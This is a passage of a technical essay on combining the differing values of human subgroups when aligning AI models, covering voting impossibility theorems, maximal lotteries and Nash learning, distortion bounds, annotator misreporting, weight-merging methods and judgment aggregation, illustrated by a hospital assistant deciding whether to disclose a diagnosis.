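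Either way, one subgroup has prevailed on a pair against everyone else. By independence, it would prevail on that pair whatever anyone thought of the third option, and a short argument extends its power to every pair. Repeating the same step shrinks any decisive set of two or more subgroups until a single subgroup is left as dictator. The proof doesn't use subgroup sizes, so weighting the votes by size doesn't avoid this result.

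A designer must therefore give up at least one condition. Few would accept a dictator or overrule a unanimous preference, which leaves three candidates.

The designer could prevent majority cycles by ruling out some rankings. Cycles can't occur if the options lie along a line and every subgroup likes an option less the further it is from its favourite on either side. But no subgroup would then rank the middle option last, and in the diagnosis example each option is some subgroup's last choice, so the rule would have no answer for that case.

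If we give up independence, we can use the Borda rule or a rule that ignores the narrowest majority. Ignoring the 60% majority for Family over Tell leaves the ranking Tell, Ask, Family, which is also A's ranking. But under either rule, adding or removing an option can reverse the order of two others, as extra wordings did under the Borda rule.

The designer could also stop requiring a full ranking, since the assistant only has to choose an action. This seems the most promising concession when the list of options is arbitrary, although it gives up some coherence. A fourth escape is to use scores as well as rankings, but this brings back the problem of putting the models' scores on a common scale.

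### Maximal lotteries

A rule that doesn't have to produce a ranking can choose at random, with carefully set probabilities. Halpern and colleagues describe *maximal lotteries*, which Germain Kreweras introduced and Peter Fishburn developed. Imagine a game in which two players each name an option without seeing the other's choice. The first player wins the margin by which people prefer her option to her opponent's, and the opponent loses the same amount:

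| First player's option | Against Tell | Against Ask | Against Family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell | 0 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Ask | −0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Family | 0.20 | −0.50 | 0 |

A maximal lottery is the mix of options with the best guaranteed average result:

$$p^\star \in \arg\max_p \min_q \sum_{x,y} p(x)\,q(y)\,M(x,y)$$

Here $M(x,y)$ is the margin in the table, and $p$ and $q$ are the two players' probabilities. Because the players are in the same position, neither can guarantee more than zero. In the diagnosis example, the maximal lottery is Tell with probability 0.5, Ask with 0.2 and Family with 0.3. Its average result against each option is:

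- against Tell, 0.2 × (−0.30) + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0
- against Ask, 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.3 × (−0.50) = 0
- against Family, 0.5 × (−0.20) + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0

No opponent can therefore beat the lottery on average, and any other mix would lose to at least one option.

If one option beats every other by a majority, the maximal lottery always chooses it. Adding an exact copy of an option doesn't change that option's total probability, so the lottery avoids one of the Borda rule's faults. But Halpern and colleagues warn that adding a near copy can change the lottery, however similar it is to the original.

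The lottery can also respond oddly when people change their minds. Suppose a seventh of B's members, 5% of all people, move Tell above Family while keeping Ask first. Tell's probability rises to 56%, as it should, but Family's also rises, from 30% to 33%, although Family has only lost support. This happens because, in a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The switch narrows Family's margin over Tell, which lowers Ask's probability and raises those of the other two.

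A drawback of giving up a full ranking is that removing one option can sharply change how often the others are chosen. If the law ruled out Ask, which the lottery chose only a fifth of the time, Family would beat Tell by 60% to 40%. The assistant would then always let the family decide, and Tell's probability would fall from one half to zero.

### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model can write far too many answers to list in a table. *Nash learning from human feedback* plays the same game with whole policies. It defines $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ as the probability that people prefer a response from policy $\pi$ to one from policy $\pi'$, then looks for

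$$\pi^\star \in \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

The developer trains a model to predict which of two responses people prefer. Because this model doesn't have to score each response separately, it can represent cyclic preferences, which an ordinary reward model can't. For a single prompt with a fixed list of responses and no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the result is a maximal lottery.

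In practice the policy trains against opponents derived from its earlier versions. If it only learned to beat the latest version, it could cycle forever from Tell to Family to Ask and back to Tell. Averaging over past versions can prevent this in simple games. Developers also usually penalise both players for drifting from the starting model, which gives the game a single equilibrium.

Separately learned value models could replace the annotators here. For each pair of responses, the developer would add up the shares of the subgroups whose models prefer the first. Each subgroup has to cast its whole vote for one response, because if its model split the vote according to the Bradley-Terry formula, doubling the model's scores would again increase the subgroup's influence.

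### Does a lottery settle a moral conflict?

A lottery determines what the assistant will do, and over many patients it gives every subgroup some influence. Diamond's example of two patients with equal claims to one dose of a drug shows why a lottery can be fair. But subgroups that disagree about whether to tell a patient the diagnosis aren't competing for a scarce good. Someone who believes that hiding the truth wrongs a patient has no reason to accept hiding it from one patient because the previous patient was told.

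People may also dislike the lottery itself. If the original scores describe the subgroups' attitudes to gambles, the lottery is worth 6.0 to A, 4.3 to B and 8.1 to C. A and C, 65% of people, would then prefer Tell for certain to the lottery, and B and C, 60% of people, would prefer Family for certain. The game doesn't account for this because it compares one draw with another, not the lottery as a whole with a certain option.

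Halpern and colleagues write that a lottery over a cycle "records the unresolved disagreement". That may be enough for the tone of a greeting, where variety does little harm. In the hospital, a fresh draw for each patient can treat similar patients differently, as the maximin mix can. The hospital could draw once and make the result a standing rule, but the losing subgroups would then have no influence on any later case.

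### How much welfare voting can lose

Votes also leave out how much people care. Suppose B cares intensely about Ask and nobody else cares much about any option. The three rankings could be the same as before, but choosing Tell would produce almost none of the possible benefit. The maximal lottery would produce a fifth of it, because it chooses Ask a fifth of the time.

*Distortion* measures this loss as the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the chosen policy, in the worst case consistent with the votes. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 5 means the rule may achieve only a fifth of the highest possible average utility.

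Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated the distortion of the main training methods. They assumed that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each person chooses by a Bradley-Terry formula with a noise parameter, written here as $\eta$:

$$P(x \succ y) = \sigma\big(\eta\,(u(x) - u(y))\big)$$

Annotators who make fewer mistakes reveal less about how strongly they feel. When $\eta$ is large, people nearly always pick the option they like better, so their choices show little beyond which option they prefer. People choose almost at random when $\eta$ is small, but the percentages in a large sample still reflect the strength of their preferences.

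If each person makes only one comparison, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

even with unlimited data. Nash learning achieves exactly this figure. For ordinary Bradley-Terry reward learning, which follows the Borda rule, Gölz and colleagues prove an upper bound equal to its square when nothing ties the policy to a starting model.

| η | Chance of picking an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Nash learning | Upper bound for reward learning |
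|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The true figure for reward learning may be below its upper bound, but for large $\eta$ it is at least about $\eta$, which is roughly twice the figure for Nash learning.

Some loss is unavoidable, as an example with $\eta = 10$ shows. About 5% of people value one reply at 1 and every other reply at 0. The remaining 95% value that reply at 0 and every other at 0.01. If the shares are set exactly right, every pair splits 50–50, because the minority's strong preference balances the majority's weak one. The first reply's average utility is about 0.048, roughly five times the others' 0.0095, but no one can tell from the votes which reply is the valuable one.

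The proof for Nash learning uses two straight lines. On the relevant range, the S-shaped curve is steepest at its centre, with slope $L = 1/4$, and its average slope from the centre to the far end is $\ell = (\sigma(\eta) - \tfrac12)/\eta$. If $U$ is average utility, these slopes give

$$P(\pi \succ \pi^*) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \eta\,\big(L\,U(\pi) - \ell\,U(\pi^*)\big)$$

Let $\pi$ be the Nash policy and $\pi^*$ the policy with the highest average utility. The Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with any other policy, so the left side is at least zero. Therefore $U(\pi^*)/U(\pi)$ is at most $L/\ell$, which is the bound above.

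Reward learning can do much worse once training has to keep the policy close to the starting model. Suppose there are three replies, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and $\eta$ is still 10. Nearly everyone values $c$ at 1, $a$ at 0.1 and $b$ at 0, but one person in 4,000 values $b$ at 1 and the other two replies at 0. Almost every comparison in the data involves $c$, which the starting model hardly ever writes. Against $c$, reply $b$ wins 0.030% of the time and $a$ wins 0.025%, so $b$ gets a higher reward than $a$. The policy can't move far towards $c$, so it moves to $b$, even though the average utility of $a$ is 400 times that of $b$.

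Gölz and colleagues prove that this loss can grow exponentially with $\eta$. It can grow without limit if developers don't draw the two responses in a pair independently. Nash learning keeps its original bound in both cases.

These results are a strong reason to prefer Nash learning to fitting one reward model to everyone's choices, at least if the worst case matters. They are less relevant to merging separate models, because the lower bound assumes that nobody knows which people belong together. If the members of each subgroup shared the same utilities and every subgroup had the same $\eta$, large samples would determine the utilities up to a constant, and adding them would lose nothing. Voting is attractive when those assumptions are doubtful, as they usually are.

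Knowing people's groups also makes it possible to train one policy that can treat members of different groups differently, as Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) do in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. Their algorithm gives every group the same distortion bound, even when groups overlap, and the data it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Running Nash learning separately for each group fails when groups overlap, because a person in several groups can receive only one lottery. Treating each combination of memberships as its own group would turn ten groups into as many as 1,024.

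In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training, the worst-served group's distortion averaged 1.08 with this method, against 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. Brodkey and colleagues also show that a group's distortion approaches 1 if nearly all its members share a favourite that the policy is free to choose. Like personalised chatbots, the method helps only where people can get different answers, so it doesn't help the patient and her relatives, who must share one.

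### Voting over policies

An assistant that acts over weeks makes many connected decisions, so the developer may want the subgroups to vote on whole policies. There are usually too many policies to list, so Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, describe each one by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible descriptions form a solid with flat faces. A policy's rank for a subgroup is the fraction of the solid's volume that the subgroup likes no better than that policy. Multiplying a subgroup's rewards by ten doesn't change any rank.

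In the diagnosis example, the solid is a triangle with Tell, Ask and Family at its corners and every mix of them inside. One of the rules, *max-quantile*, scores each policy by its rank with the subgroup that ranks it lowest, then chooses the policy with the highest score. In this example, the chosen policy uses each option about a third of the time, and each subgroup prefers it to 47% of the policies in the triangle. Alamdari and colleagues prove that with three options the rule can always reach at least 44%. As the number of situations and actions grows, this guarantee falls towards $1/e$, or about 37%, but never below it, however many subgroups there are.

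They also adapted the Borda rule and *approval voting*, in which each subgroup approves the policies in its top few per cent and the policy with the most approvals wins. In the strictest version, each subgroup approves only its very best policies. They proved that no fast algorithm for this version can always find a policy with close to the most approvals unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

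They tested the rules on a simulated inspector who can monitor at most one of five warehouses at a time. In one setting, each of five parties cared about a different warehouse, and their penalties varied randomly in size. The inequality index below is 0 when all parties do equally well, and higher Nash welfare is better.

| Rule | Inequality (Gini index) | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | 0.439 | 0.050 |
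| Worst-off party first | 0.286 | 0.221 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 |

The sum almost ignored one party. But the experiment applied both the sum and the worst-off rule to rewards on arbitrary scales, then measured the results on normalised scales. A sum of range-normalised rewards, which is also unaffected by rescaling, would have been a fairer comparison.

Measuring rank by volume removes the dependence on each subgroup's scale, but the ranks still depend on the developer's arbitrary choice of how to describe the available actions. For example, if the developer lists two wordings of Tell as separate actions, more of the solid lies close to Tell, and every policy's rank can change.

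### Misreporting

Every rule so far treats the scores reported for each subgroup as true. Under the weighted sum, Tell wins the diagnosis example with 6.60 points to Ask's 6.25. B, which scores Tell 1 and Ask 10, can change the result by exaggerating its score for Ask to 12, which makes Ask win with 6.95. B's true score for the outcome then rises from 1 to 10, but the weighted total of all the true scores falls from 6.60 to 6.25.

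A ceiling of 10 doesn't fully solve the problem. B can report 0 for Tell instead of 1, which produces a tie. C can then protect Tell by reporting 10 for it and 0 for Ask. If everyone exaggerates like this, the scores are all zeros and tens, and they lose the information about intensity that justified adding them.

Voting rules can also be manipulated. Under the Borda rule with size weights, Ask wins with 1.10 points. If C falsely ranks Tell above Family, Tell wins with 1.30 points, and C scores Tell 9 but Ask only 3. The same false ranking also manipulates the maximal lottery. Tell then beats each rival by a majority, so the assistant always chooses Tell, which C prefers to the original lottery.

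The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that this weakness is general. If a voting rule always names one winner, at least three options can win, and voters may hold any ranking, then some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting unless the rule is a dictatorship. Some rules that use chance avoid this problem. For example, the developer can draw a subgroup at random in proportion to its size and follow its first choice. A subgroup's report matters only when that subgroup is drawn, so lying never helps. In the diagnosis example, this gives Tell 40% of the time, Ask 35% and Family 25%. But the rule never chooses a compromise that is everyone's second choice.

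In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) apply the theorem to annotators. A method is *strategyproof* if annotators always do best by answering honestly. They prove that with $k$ annotators, any strategyproof method may achieve only $1/k$ of the best possible average reward in the worst case. Existing methods, including MaxMin-RLHF, are not strategyproof, and one dishonest annotator can ruin the result of a method that maximises the average.

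One of their examples has two annotators and two features, which we can call facts and warmth. The first annotator cares only about facts and the second only about warmth. One reply scores 0.5 on each feature, and the other scores 0.75 on facts and 0 on warmth. If both annotators report their weights honestly, adding the weights favours the first reply by 1 to 0.75. If the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes facts, she cancels out the second annotator's weight, and the second reply wins by 0.75 to 0.5.

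Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a partial fix. Their method, like the procedures here, starts from separately fitted models. It takes the median of the annotators' weights on each feature, then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible estimate of those medians. An annotator whose weight is above the median can't raise the median by exaggerating. If policies can vary each feature freely, the possible gain from lying shrinks towards zero as each annotator answers more questions.

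The average reward approaches the best possible only if the number of annotators grows as well. A developer merging three subgroups would have only three voters, so this part of the guarantee would be of little use. The median also ignores a strong minority interest. If three subgroups give warmth weights of 0, 0 and 9, the median is 0.

Another remedy is to charge groups for influence. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider groups that each report a reward model and a size to a company. The company trains one language model on the weighted sum of the rewards, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Without payments, a group can always gain by understating the reward of its least favourite response, whatever the other groups report, provided that the group isn't indifferent between responses, it gives every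 response a positive reward, and every response keeps some probability after training.

Sun and colleagues give groups a reason to report honestly by extending the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment, which charges each group for the loss its report causes the others. In the diagnosis example with a plain weighted sum, the other two subgroups would get 6.25 weighted points from Tell if B were absent. If B exaggerates until Ask wins, they get 2.75, so B owes 3.50. B's true gain is only 0.35 × 9 = 3.15, so lying leaves it worse off. When everyone is honest, Tell wins and B pays nothing.

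This is a reasonable arrangement for the cases Sun and colleagues have in mind, such as departments of one company that share core values and split the cost of a model, but it is much harder to defend for patients and their families. Someone would have to convert moral preferences into money, and a poor subgroup that couldn't afford the charge could lose a decision that matters greatly to it. Both papers show that misreporting can benefit a subgroup, but not that annotators do it. An annotator who answers a few questions without knowing the merge rule has little opportunity to misreport strategically, though an organised group that submits its own value model and knows how the developer will merge it has much more.

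## Combining the trained networks themselves

A developer can also skip the scores and votes, train a separate copy of a network for each subgroup or value, and average the numbers inside the copies. The result is a single working system. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, gave the basic recipe:

1. Make a copy of one pre-trained model for each reward model.
2. Fine-tune each copy on its own reward.
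3. Average the copies' network weights, $\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i$, where the coefficients $\lambda_i$ are zero or more and add up to 1.
4. Try several sets of coefficients on sample prompts and keep the set that does best by the user's own reward.

Averaging two copies of a model, each trained on a different reward, covers every trade-off between the rewards with only two training runs. Training on a weighted sum of scores requires a new run for each set of weights. Rame and colleagues found that averaging did about as well when they trained LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta, to summarise texts under two reward models, one for completeness and one for factual accuracy. They measured how far each method's trade-offs fell short of an ideal point, so lower is better. Averaging scored 0.367 on news articles and 1.176 on Reddit posts, against 0.340 and 1.186 for training on weighted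 sums.

### Why averaging can work

Suppose a toy network with two weights, $u$ and $v$, prefers Ask to Tell by $u \times v$ points. One copy has weights 3 and 1, and another has −1 and −3, so both prefer Ask by 3 points. Their average has weights 1 and −1, so it prefers Tell by 1 point, which violates the Pareto condition. The two copies reach the same preference with different weights, and averaging those weights does not preserve it.

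If both copies start with weights 2 and 1, and training moves one to 2.2 and 1 and the other to 2 and 1.1, each scores Ask 2.2 points higher. Averaging their weights gives a network that scores it 2.205 points higher. A shared starting point keeps the copies close enough that the network's output changes almost linearly between them.

Rame and colleagues rely on *linear mode connectivity*, which they define to mean that the averaged network scores at least as high on every reward as the copies do on average. This condition held in their tests on text, images and simulated walking, but it fails for networks trained from scratch. They proved an approximate version only for a simplified case in which the rewards are quadratic functions of the weights.

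### Why an average of weights is not an average of values

Suppose training moves the copies so little that averaging their weights with coefficients $\lambda_i$ also averages the logarithms of their probabilities, up to a constant. Ideal training on reward $r_i$ multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor proportional to $e^{\beta r_i}$, so the averaged network multiplies it by a factor proportional to $e^{\beta \sum_i \lambda_i r_i}$. This is the policy that ideal training on the weighted sum of the rewards would produce.

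In the diagnosis example, if $\beta = 1$, the starting model chooses all three options equally often, and the coefficients are the population shares, then the averaged network chooses Tell 54% of the time, Ask 38% and Family 7%. Running the three copies separately and averaging their probabilities would instead give 46%, 35% and 19%. Family is chosen much more often when the probabilities are averaged because subgroup C's copy usually chooses it, and subgroup A's strong dislike can't cancel that.

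Even a perfect average of weights still has the problem of a common scale, in a form that is harder to notice. If C's training run lasted longer and moved its copy further from the starting model, C would have more influence than its coefficient of 0.25 suggests. Rame and colleagues' guarantee that some set of coefficients is optimal covers only users whose reward is a weighted sum of the training rewards, so it doesn't cover maximin.

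### Interference between values

Researchers call the difference between a fine-tuned copy and the starting model the copy's *value vector*. Suppose A's training raises one network weight by 0.02 and B's lowers it by 0.02. An equal average leaves that weight where it started. If this happens throughout the network, the merged model handles the conflict just as the starting model would, although the starting model represents neither group.

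*MAPES* (2026) handles such clashes one network weight at a time. Where training raised a weight in some copies and lowered it in others, the method picks one direction. If the changes cancel exactly, it breaks the tie with a vote that gives stronger preferences more influence. The subgroups could hardly defend or dispute the result, because a single network weight has no moral meaning.

*Value Alignment Tax* (Chen and Shen, 2026) points out that training a model on one value can also shift others, and that these trade-offs remain largely unmeasured. Three recent methods are meant to control this interference.

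#### Making the value vectors independent

*Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MVA, which trains the copies one after another with DPO and penalizes statistical dependence between each new value vector and the earlier ones. The penalty uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, which detects curved relationships as well as straight-line ones. MVA then tries many combinations of the vectors, with each coefficient between 0 and 1. The coefficients don't have to sum to 1, so MVA can add two value vectors at full strength. It keeps the combinations that no other combination beats on every value.

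The team used LLaMA2-7B and two datasets of people's choices between responses. Anthropic-HH has about 160,000 pairs covering helpfulness and harmlessness, and BeaverTails has 10,000 covering helpfulness and safety. The baselines included plain weight averaging, training on one value after another, and two ways of training on both values at once. MVA gave better trade-offs than all the baselines on both datasets, as scored by separate reward models.

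Most of the gain came from the independence penalty. On Anthropic-HH, a version with neither new component scored −0.14 for helpfulness and 0.10 for harmlessness. The penalty alone raised these to 1.56 and 0.52, and adding the wider range of coefficients raised them to 1.66 and 0.61.

The paper's explanation is less convincing than its results. The paper measures interference by multiplying the gradients of two values' losses and treats a large product as strong interference. But a positive product means a small training step for one value also improves the other, while a negative product indicates conflict.

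Independence is also a strange goal for groups that disagree. If A wants more disclosure and B wants less, accurate value vectors should point in opposite directions on that question, but the penalty discourages opposition as well as agreement. The first group's copy also trains freely, while each later copy has to stay independent of the earlier ones, so the order of training matters and someone has to decide which group goes first.

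#### Removing the conflicts from the data

With the same two lead authors, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VC-Soup*, locate the trouble in the training data, where many pairs contain one response that is more helpful and another that is more harmless. They train a reward model for each value and calculate $g_i$, the normalised gap by which value $i$'s model prefers the response that people chose. A pair's consistency is

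$$\mathrm{VC} = \frac{\sum_i g_i}{\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}}$$

where $n$ is the number of values. With gaps of 2 and 1, the consistency is 0.95. With gaps of 2 and −1, it is 0.32. For two values, a threshold of about 0.71 keeps only the pairs on which both reward models prefer the chosen response. VC-soup trains a copy on each value's remaining pairs, averages the copies with many sets of coefficients, and keeps the undominated results.

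The supporting theory is a bound on what merging can cost. For two copies, the merged network's loss exceeds the weighted average of their losses by at most

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda(1-\lambda)\,L\,\lVert\theta_i - \theta_j\rVert^2$$

where $L$ limits how sharply the loss curves and $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ are the value vectors. Halving the distance between them cuts the maximum cost to a quarter. Filtering did bring the vectors closer and made their directions more alike, while MVA pushes the similarity of directions towards zero. Both methods beat plain averaging, so neither similarity nor independence can be the whole explanation.

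An experiment on Anthropic-HH separates the effect of filtering from that of merging:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −0.27 | −0.52 |
| Unfiltered copies, merged | 1.62 | −0.01 |
| Filtered helpfulness copy alone | 2.10 | 0.12 |
| Filtered harmlessness copy alone | 1.25 | 0.71 |
| Filtered copies, merged (VC-soup) | 2.20 | 0.57 |

A single copy trained on filtered helpfulness data is both more helpful and more harmless than the merge of copies trained on unfiltered data. Merging the filtered copies still helps, since the result is more helpful than either copy and nearly as harmless as the more harmless one.

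The team also added honesty as a third value:

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −0.27 | −0.52 | −3.24 |
| Plain weight averaging | 1.28 | −1.38 | 0.68 |
| MVA | 2.11 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| Joint training on all three | 1.78 | 0.46 | 2.04 |
| VC-soup | 2.62 | 0.11 | 4.44 |

*VC-Soup* reports the best average score for its method, but joint training produced a more harmless model. The average combines scores from reward models with different scales. Honesty scores ranged from −14.4 to 4.4 across all the methods tested, and helpfulness scores only from −1.6 to 2.6, so honesty accounts for 83% of VC-soup's lead over joint training. In a separate comparison on the two-value datasets, GPT-4 judged VC-soup's responses better than every baseline's on each value.

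When subgroups conflict, the filter removes the cases that need a decision. Every pair of options in the diagnosis example has at least one subgroup on each side, so a threshold strict enough to require unanimity would delete all three pairs. The merged assistant might then handle uncontroversial requests very well, while its answer in this example depended on the starting model and whatever carried over from other cases. The experiments provide some evidence of this problem, since stricter filtering narrowed the range of trade-offs the developer could reach by changing the coefficients.

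#### Separating what the values share

*Disentangling Consensus and Value-Specific Representations for Controllable Pluralistic Value Alignment of LLMs* (2026) notes that real data on different values overlap, so the copies trained on them are very similar. Strengthening one value can then change the others. The paper's method, DisAlign, extracts a consensus component from the trained copies and subtracts it. It then builds a subspace for each value using a spectral decomposition, which finds the main directions in what remains. The developer can adjust these subspaces separately.

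As a simplified example, suppose two value vectors are (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their shared part is the average, (3, 0). Increasing the first vector mostly adds more of the shared part, which also affects the second value. Subtracting the shared part leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so increasing the first no longer changes the shared part. But these remainders are exact opposites, so more of one still means less of the other. The developer can now see where the values disagree but still has to settle the disagreement.

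In experiments on three datasets, each covering a different value framework, the paper reports cleaner separation and more accurate control than existing methods achieved. This would help a developer who has already decided how much each value should count. The consensus component is a direction in the network's weights, so people can't read and dispute it as they could a shared principle stated in words.

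### Combining answers instead of weights

The copies can also stay separate and each give an answer, which another model then combines. This avoids interference inside the network but requires running several models for every request. When Rame and colleagues compared the two methods on image captions, averaging predictions did better than averaging weights but took twice as much compute to run.

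Dognin, Rios and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation*, trained five copies of a 12-billion-parameter chatbot, one for each of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Another model receives the five answers and a profile of how strongly the user holds each value, then writes one reply. Training made each copy's answers score higher on its value. For example, the estimated probability that an answer conformed to loyalty rose from 74% to 98%, and to care from 75% to 97%, but these estimates come from the same kind of classifiers that supplied the training reward.

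The team judged the combined system only by ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a reply shares with a reference answer. Opposite answers can therefore score almost the same, since "she should be told" and "she should not be told" differ by one word. The system had also been trained on reference answers from the same collection, unlike the models it was compared with, so its higher score is weak evidence about values.

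*Modular Pluralism* (2024) comes closer to real subgroups. It fine-tuned six small language models, each on news or social media from the left, centre or right. Each model writes a comment on the user's question. A larger model can then summarise all the comments, select the one that best fits a requested viewpoint, or answer once for each comment and average the resulting probabilities, weighted by each community's share of the population.

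With the averaging method, the system's answers to international survey questions were on average 14.9% closer to those of each country's respondents. The gain was 25.8% for the United States and 9.3% for Nigeria, as expected given the mostly Western training texts. For Nigeria, one of the larger models, LLaMA2-13B before alignment training, did worse with the comments than without them (a distance of 0.296 against 0.274). Adding a model trained on African cultural texts reduced the distance for African countries by 6.7%.

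The larger model had considerable influence of its own on the summaries. Only 51% of the communities' comments appeared in the final answer, and 34% of the answer's sentences contained nothing from those comments. So the model that combines the answers acts as an extra subgroup with no declared weight. The averaging method also relies on each community model representing its population well, which *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) calls a strong assumption that is difficult to test.

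*VISPA* (2026) produces the comments with one model instead of separate ones, which reduces the training needed. It selects values relevant to the question and steers the model's internal activity towards each in turn. It reports strong results on health and general questions in all three of *Modular Pluralism*'s modes, but the output still represents several views. A summary of opposing views may be the best answer to a question about medical ethics, but it doesn't settle whether the hospital's assistant should disclose this patient's diagnosis.

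### What a direct test would look like

These experiments show that merging networks can improve average scores on several qualities at once. Most people want both helpfulness and harmlessness to some degree, but a group that wants disclosure and a group that wants silence disagree about what to do, even when both care about the patient. A merged model could also have high average scores while telling cancer patients everything and heart patients nothing. *VAL-Bench* (2025) argues that models must apply values consistently across contexts and offers a benchmark for comparing how reliably they do so, but none of the merging papers here tests its merged models for this.

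A direct test could use choices that members of real subgroups have made, such as those in Zhang and colleagues' five-country survey. It might go like this:

1. Fine-tune one copy per subgroup from the same starting model and merge the copies by each method. For comparison, train one model on the weighted sum of the subgroups' rewards and another by Nash learning.
2. Write families of cases that differ only in details every subgroup considers irrelevant, such as the name of the disease. Count how often each model's verdict changes.
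3. Ask about every pair among three or more options and count the cycles. Include pairs on which all the subgroups agree, and count the violations of the Pareto condition.
4. Run the same questions on the unmerged copies, to distinguish contradictions that merging created from those already present.
5. Ask members of each subgroup to judge the merged model's decisions on new cases.

Varying the merging coefficient can also test whether a merged network decides as a weighted sum of subgroup scores would. With two subgroups, a weighted sum switches between two options at most once as weight shifts from one group to the other, because the difference between the options' totals changes linearly. If a merged network switched from Tell to Ask and back to Tell as the coefficient rose, a weighted sum of fixed subgroup scores could not explain its decisions.

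## Merging judgments and rules without contradiction

A value model can also consist of statements. Suppose the developer in the diagnosis example asks each subgroup about three statements:

- **p:** the patient can decide for herself.
- **q:** the assistant must tell everything to whoever can decide.
- **r:** the assistant must tell the patient everything.

All three subgroups agree that r holds exactly when p and q both hold.

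| | Share of people | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 35% | yes | no | no |
| C | 25% | no | yes | no |
| Majority | | yes (75%) | yes (65%) | no (60%) |

B thinks the patient should choose how much to hear, and C thinks the decision belongs to her family. Each subgroup is consistent, but the majority verdicts contradict one another. The philosopher Philip Pettit named this the *discursive dilemma*.

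Legal scholars had noticed this problem earlier in courts with several judges. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) gives a version in which a court must rule for the plaintiff if there was a contract and the defendant breached it. One judge finds a contract but no breach, another finds no contract but conduct that would have breached one, and the third finds both a contract and a breach. A majority finds a contract and a majority finds a breach, yet two of the three judges rule for the defendant.

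### The List-Pettit theorem

A different way of counting would not help. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, prove that no procedure for combining people's verdicts meets all four of these conditions:

- **Universal domain.** The procedure works for any combination of rational sets of verdicts. A set is rational if it answers every question, never accepts both a statement and its negation, and accepts whatever follows from the statements it accepts.
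- **Anonymity.** If people swap their sets of verdicts, the result stays the same.
- **Systematicity.** The merged verdict on a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and in the same way for every statement.
- **Collective rationality.** The merged verdicts are themselves rational.

The theorem applies to any group of two or more people and any list that contains two independent statements, the statement that both are true, and the statement that they are not both true. In the hospital example, r serves as the statement that both are true.

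The proof uses the same pattern as the table. If three people hold the verdicts of A, B and C, then p, q and "not r" have two supporters each, so anonymity and systematicity require the procedure to accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them is a contradiction. Rejecting "not r" means accepting r, but p and q follow from r, so the procedure cannot reject p and q. For a larger odd number of people, we add pairs in which one person accepts p, q and r and the other rejects them, so each pair adds one supporter to p, q and "not r". An even number of people can split evenly over r, and the procedure must then accept both r and "not r", or neither.

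Weighting the subgroups by size doesn't avoid the theorem, because it then applies to the people in them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one of the later, stronger results, a theorem by Franz Dietrich and Christian List for lists of statements like this one. If the merged verdict on each statement depends only on people's verdicts on that statement, and the procedure respects unanimous verdicts, then one person dictates every result. This theorem implies Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties.

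### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

The hospital could hold votes on p and q only and derive r from the results. With this *premise-based* procedure, the assistant tells the patient everything. If the hospital instead uses a *conclusion-based* procedure, holding a vote on r only, the assistant doesn't tell her everything.

Premise-based voting gives the assistant reasons that support its decision, but it can override a unanimous verdict. In an example from List and Pettit, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each would agree only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different premise, so every premise has two supporters, and premise-based voting approves the sacrifice even though all three workers oppose it.

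Conclusion-based voting respects the 60% who reject r, but the assistant can't justify the result without denying p or q, which majorities accept.

The choice between the two also assumes that people agree about which statements are premises, and List and Pettit point out that they often don't. Someone may be more certain that this patient shouldn't be told everything than that there is any general duty to tell. She would then treat r as the premise and reject q because of it. People often reason this way about morality, starting from a firm verdict on a case and coming to doubt a principle.

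Requiring a larger majority avoids contradictions but leaves some questions undecided. With $k$ statements, the rule accepts a verdict only if more than $(k-1)/k$ of people support it. Fewer than $1/k$ of people then oppose each accepted verdict, so at least one person supports all of them. Because that person's judgments are consistent, the accepted verdicts are too. Here there are three statements, so the threshold is two thirds. The 75% who accept p exceed it, but the 65% who accept q and the 60% who reject r do not. The hospital would conclude that the patient can decide for herself, but it still would not know what to tell her.

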